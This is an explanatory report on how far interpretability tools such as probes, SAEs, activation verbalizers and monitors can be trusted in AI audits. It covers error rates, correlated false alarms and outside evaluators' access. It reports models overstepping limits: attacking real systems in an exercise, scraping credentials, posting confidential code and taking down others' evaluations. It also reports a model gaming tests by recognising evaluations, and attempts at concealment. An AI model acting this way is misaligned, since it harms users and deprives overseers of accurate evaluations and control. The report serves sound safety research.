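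These results make it likely that the descriptions track something related to being tested, but they don't make the percentages meaningful in themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and that the any-of-50 rule is arbitrary. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, that rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, and at 1 in 100 it would flag 39%. The 4% figure for ordinary use is also uncertain. It is based on two flags in 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, and an evaluation at 6% is not clearly above the background.

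The groups being compared also have to differ only in the thing being measured. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe had learned to recognise the layout, because when a language model rewrote ordinary messages in the format of benchmark questions, it classed 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect.

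Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the error on the rewritten messages to 7.2%. The new probe might have learned which dataset a prompt came from instead of the prompt's purpose, since the conversational "evaluations" were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues. Still, varying format and purpose separately is a much better design than comparing tests with ordinary chat.

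The same objection applies to the realistic rewrites, because the chemistry question lost its exam layout as well as its artificial feel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did include one harder comparison, using real traffic flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get round safety rules, which is harder because it can look like a safety test. The measure was low there too. They did not include ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions. If the measure rose on those, it would be responding to layout.

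Another approach is to build a model that shows when it believes it is being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answer whenever they think they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers, and in 94% when the system prompt called the interaction an evaluation. When the prompt ruled out an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset.

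Donnelly and colleagues then treated the sign as the correct answer and tested three tools on activations from before it appeared. Across four benchmarks, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 and the best activation oracle set-up 0.63. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, reached 0.72. They did not test NLAs. The sign is an imperfect label because it appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions, and rarely on safety tests where the original model had often voiced suspicion. Some of the tools' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the label. Even so, an auditor has no reason to expect the tools to do better on a belief that leaves no visible sign.

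### Why most flags are false

Even a tool that does much better than this produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, a tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 bad transcripts and 4,995 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its flags are right. A person working full time who spent half an hour on each flagged transcript would need more than a year.

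A second check of the flagged transcripts, with the same error rates as the first tool, helps a lot if the two sets of errors are independent.

| Checks passed | Bad transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Two | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Three | 73 | 12 | 85% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18:

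$$\text{odds after } k \text{ checks} = \frac{100}{99{,}900} \times 18^k$$

For rare faults, the false-alarm rate matters more than the hit rate. A stricter version of the tool that caught half the bad transcripts but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would give 50 true and 100 false flags, so a third of its flags would be right after a single check. But it would miss 50 bad transcripts, compared with 19 after two checks by the original tool.

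### Two tools, one set of activations

The 24% assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that a harmless transcript that fools the first is no more likely than any other harmless transcript to fool the second. Two tools that read the same activations are unlikely to meet that condition. If the model represents a spy-themed birthday party in much the same way as a story about lying, an SAE label, an NLA description and an oracle's answer may all refer to deception because they are based on the same misleading activations.

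If the second tool wrongly flagged half of the first tool's false alarms instead of 5%, both tools would flag about 2,500 harmless transcripts along with the 81 bad ones. Only 3% of those flags would be correct, barely better than with one tool.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the claims in NLA descriptions. This is useful evidence that the claims were not made up by the verbalizer, but little evidence that the activation means what both tools suggest. Tools can also fail together. On one of the four benchmarks in Donnelly and colleagues' results, all three kinds of tool scored between 0.51 and 0.53, close to guessing, so combining them would probably not have helped.

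Another check is to train the same tool again and compare the results. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA three times from different random starting points. Scores on one test, which looked for signs that the model knew it had made something up, varied so much between runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare versions. A second run can expose errors caused by randomness in training, but it will repeat errors that come from the activations.

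An auditor can measure how much two tools' errors overlap by running both on 2,000 transcripts that she knows are harmless. If each wrongly flags 5% and their errors are independent, both should flag about 5 of the same transcripts. If both flag the same 50, she should treat the second tool as adding almost nothing. Checks that use other evidence, such as prompt edits or a company's records, are more likely to be independent. A language model that reads the transcript may be more independent than a second activation tool, but a spy theme could mislead it too.

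### Leads, flags and findings

The check an output needs depends on what the auditor does with it. An output used only as a lead needs very little checking, because it will be followed by a test. The auditor should use a random sample to estimate roughly how often the tool is wrong, so that she can plan for the tests. If the lead came from a search through thousands of features, correcting for false discoveries will reduce the number of chance matches she tests. A lead that an agent can easily test doesn't need a person's approval.

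Someone may block a response or open an investigation because of a monitor's flag, so the operator needs to know the tool's hit rate and false-alarm rate on the kind of traffic it will watch, and the share of flags that are right at a realistic base rate. The operator can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic that people have reviewed. The hit rate is harder to estimate because it usually comes from planted examples, and real faults may be less obvious. The operator should run a second check before anybody acts on a flag, preferably one that does not read the activations. Checking all 5,085 flags in the example with automated prompt edits would cost about $5,000 to $10,000, at CHIVE's cost of $1 to $2 per investigation.

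Each part of an audit finding needs a check suited to it. The report on the booking assistant claimed that the assistant gave false refund terms, knew they were false, and gave them in order to deceive. The transcript and the venue's records settle the first claim. Prompt edits can show whether the spy theme affected the answer. The assistant's own records show that it had only the old terms, so an auditor can reject the claim that it knew the terms were false, and therefore the claim of deceit, without examining activations.

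If the new terms had been in the assistant's records, the claim about what it knew would be harder to judge. Steering could show whether changing the assistant's representation of the terms changes its answer, and group comparisons could show whether the tool's output varies with what the model has been told. Neither test would prove that the assistant intended to deceive. The auditor could report that the assistant had the right terms and gave the wrong ones. The auditor should report any description of its motive separately, as a tool's output, with the tool's error rate and the tests it has passed.

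Reporting that a model is clean takes the most evidence. Suppose an auditor's procedure, including the follow-up of flags, would confirm 81% of bad transcripts, and it confirms none of the 10,000 it checks. The true rate of bad transcripts could still be as high as about 4 in 10,000. That limit holds only if the 81% applies to the fault in question, and the auditor can measure that percentage only for faults she has thought to plant.

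## What do laboratories and outside evaluators accept as evidence today?

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that describe its models' activations in text. Lindsey considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The interpretability team's older goal was to explain networks completely, component by component. The team now gives more priority to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors that read only a model's words may now catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

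This trend makes a company depend more on its second line of defence. Suppose a monitor that reads text catches 80 of 100 incidents, and a monitor that reads activations catches half of the other 20. Together they catch 90. If models write down less of their reasoning and the text monitor catches only 40, the activation monitor catches half of the remaining 60, and the total falls to 70. The activation monitor's share of the catches rises from one in nine to three in seven, although it is no more reliable than before.

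The team also investigates incidents after they happen. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits directed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and claims about that are the hardest kind to check.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. The investigators then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

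The edit shows that the model didn't need to believe it was in a simulation to act as it did. It can't show what the model believed the first time, but that matters less for deciding how dangerous the behaviour is. The test required no activations, and Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

### How developers word what they find

Researchers often word their published findings to match the strength of their evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLA descriptions "suggest" why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, and that these descriptions led them to "discover" the malformed training data. They claim "causal evidence" about the planned rhyme only after their steering experiment changed it.

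Their abstract is less careful. It describes unverbalised evaluation awareness as "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Nobody can observe such beliefs, so someone who reads only the abstract will mistake an inference for an observation.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, uses more cautious wording. The model had inspected the memory of running processes to find credentials, posted confidential code publicly against the user's intent, and taken down everyone's evaluations when asked to end one. The summary reports that analysis with dictionary learning (the approach behind SAEs) and activation verbalizers pointed to internal features "associated with concealment" and strategic manipulation during these episodes.

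Saying that a feature is "associated with" concealment is a modest claim, because a feature that responds to stories about concealment would also fit that description. A hurried reader may still conclude that the model was hiding something. The record of the model's actions doesn't depend on the feature, so a wrong label would undermine only the suggested motive.

In formal safety arguments, interpretability has served as supporting evidence. One claim in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 is that the model could not have undermined the company's assessment of its alignment. The report lists "exploratory interpretability" investigations as one of several items supporting that claim, after tests of the model's ability to sabotage work, the faithfulness of its written reasoning, and exercises with model organisms.

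### Google DeepMind's test of usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges tools by what they help people do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now tries to solve practical problems on the way to safe advanced AI.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in the company's usual alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this among the cases that most influenced the team's thinking.

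The 8% comes from an altered model, so it is only a rough estimate of how the normal model behaves when it believes it is unobserved. The steering only partly removed the awareness, which would make the figure too low, but it could also have disturbed the model in other ways, which might make the figure too high. Still, the result was enough to show that the 0% score could not be trusted. The researchers reached that result by changing the model and counting what it did, without having to accept a tool's description of the model's thoughts.

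Nanda and colleagues generalise this into a rule that researchers should choose a proxy task, an objective task that gives measurable feedback and stands in for the real goal. A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would convince them that they were closer to that goal. Their counterexample is their own team's work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and say they learned little from this about whether SAEs make models easier to interpret. They could not say how much error was acceptable, or what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

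They learned more from practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) were similarly poor.

Nanda and colleagues also recommend what they call method minimalism: researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complex ones only when those fail. For an auditor, this means a tool has to outperform an agent that only chats with the model. Most of the tools in AuditBench would have failed that test, as would all the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried on behaviour that had not been deliberately planted in the model.

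A test of usefulness does not show that any particular output is true. An NLA could help an agent win an auditing game by mentioning the right theme once among invented details. If an auditor then quoted one of those details in a finding, the win would not be evidence that the detail was true.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the approach from the opposite side. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources and has to compete with less demanding methods that ignore the model's internals, so work survives if it improves a metric, even if it produces no understanding. It argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that the auditor wants to monitor. The objection about tracing is fair, but the objection about invented thoughts is too sweeping if it means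 that NLAs never help, since they led researchers to the cause of the Russian replies.

### What outside evaluators can check

AI companies still do much of the safety testing of their own models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. Outsiders mostly see what the developer reports, though this has begun to change.

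The central claim about hidden faults in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report combines four arguments for this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained the current models, and the assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

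These arguments strengthen one another only if they can fail independently. Suppose the odds of a hidden fault start at 1 to 4, and each argument divides them by three. Four independent arguments bring the odds to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If a faulty model that recognises tests would satisfy all four, they count as little more than one argument, and the probability is nearer 8%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Evidence from inside the model could help, if it were reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally.

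METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

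METR's reviewers doubted the hit rate of detection, which is the number that matters most when a developer reports finding nothing. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's account of its evidence but could not rerun a monitor or a verbalizer. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

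METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was milder. It found the evidence about Opus 4.6 generally clearly represented, but noted places where more analysis would help. The two verdicts are compatible because evidence can be clearly presented without ruling out a fault.

OpenAI has gone further in letting outsiders look for themselves, at least on paper. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, and the newsletter thezvi describes what the agreements cover.

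| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment, by analysing the model's internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
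| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |

Goodfire and Transluce both build tools for understanding models, but only Goodfire's assignment covers activations. Its main readers are the engineers who can fix the problems it finds, so they will mostly use its findings as leads for debugging. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests and their results, with access to selected models. METR will work from model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), records of behaviour and monitoring logs. None of the announced assignments includes certifying that an interpretability tool is accurate.

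Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The same rule would suit the output of an activation explainer, which, like an employee's account, may be wrong without being intended to mislead.

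Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, and thezvi argues that these brief pilots fall well short of that. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

### No pass mark

No developer, evaluator or standards body appears to have set an error rate that an interpretability tool must meet, or a test it must pass, before an audit can cite its output. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, likewise conclude that researchers have no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit interpretability experiments.

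Laboratories and outside evaluators begin with a dispute that peer review did not settle, in which two published studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made it impossible to compare them.

Activation patching, a common way to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour, shows how this can happen. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then copy the activation of a single component k from the first run into the second. The component's score is the change in some measure of performance F:

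$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ restored}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of metric F can change which components look important. Suppose F is the gap between the model's scores for the right word and a wrong one, and researchers test components A and B on two prompts. On the first prompt, restoring A raises the gap from −8 to −2, and restoring B does nothing. On the second, restoring B raises it from −1 to 2, and restoring A does nothing. On average, A raises the gap by 3 and B by 1.5. If the researchers instead measure the probability of choosing the right word over the wrong one, A raises it by about 6 percentage points on average and B by about 31. Two careful teams could therefore identify different components as the most important from the same data.

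Lan and colleagues list common mistakes and give a guideline for each. The last column applies the guidelines to the spy feature from the booking assistant example, whose label was "deceiving the user".

| Mistake | Guideline | What the auditor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that fails on other data | Test it on altered inputs and new kinds of text | Whether the feature fires on a museum page about cipher machines |
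| Cherry-picked examples | Use random or complete data, and report the failures | Lies on which the feature stayed silent |
| No sanity check | Repeat the analysis on a random model or with scrambled labels | How well another feature's label would have scored |
| No causal test | Switch components off or patch them | Whether the assistant still gives the wrong refund terms |

The guidelines are deliberately general because Lan and colleagues want the details to come from a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms, and revise the guidelines as they learn. They advise against adopting or trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

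Their proposal would also track which claims depend on which evidence. In the booking assistant's case, the finding of deceit depends on the label, and the label depends on twenty passages from thrillers. If a later study showed that the feature responds to spy stories, the system would identify every audit that had cited the label, which someone would now have to do from memory.

Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. In biology, the MIAME standard lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. In medicine, reviewers use the GRADE framework to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Neither sets a pass mark for results. For interpretability tools, a reporting standard like MIAME would be easier to introduce than a maximum error rate, because the rate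 an auditor can tolerate depends on how rare the fault is and on what happens after the tool raises a flag. Such a standard could require a report to name the tool, the layer and the text collection, and to give the error rate on a random sample of the outputs it cites.

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advises developers running ordinary safety tests to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test set-up so that others can reproduce the results. The last recommendation is hard to follow for activation tools. Outsiders can download NLAs for open models and repeat published experiments, but they can't repeat an experiment on a commercial model's activations unless the developer gives them access.
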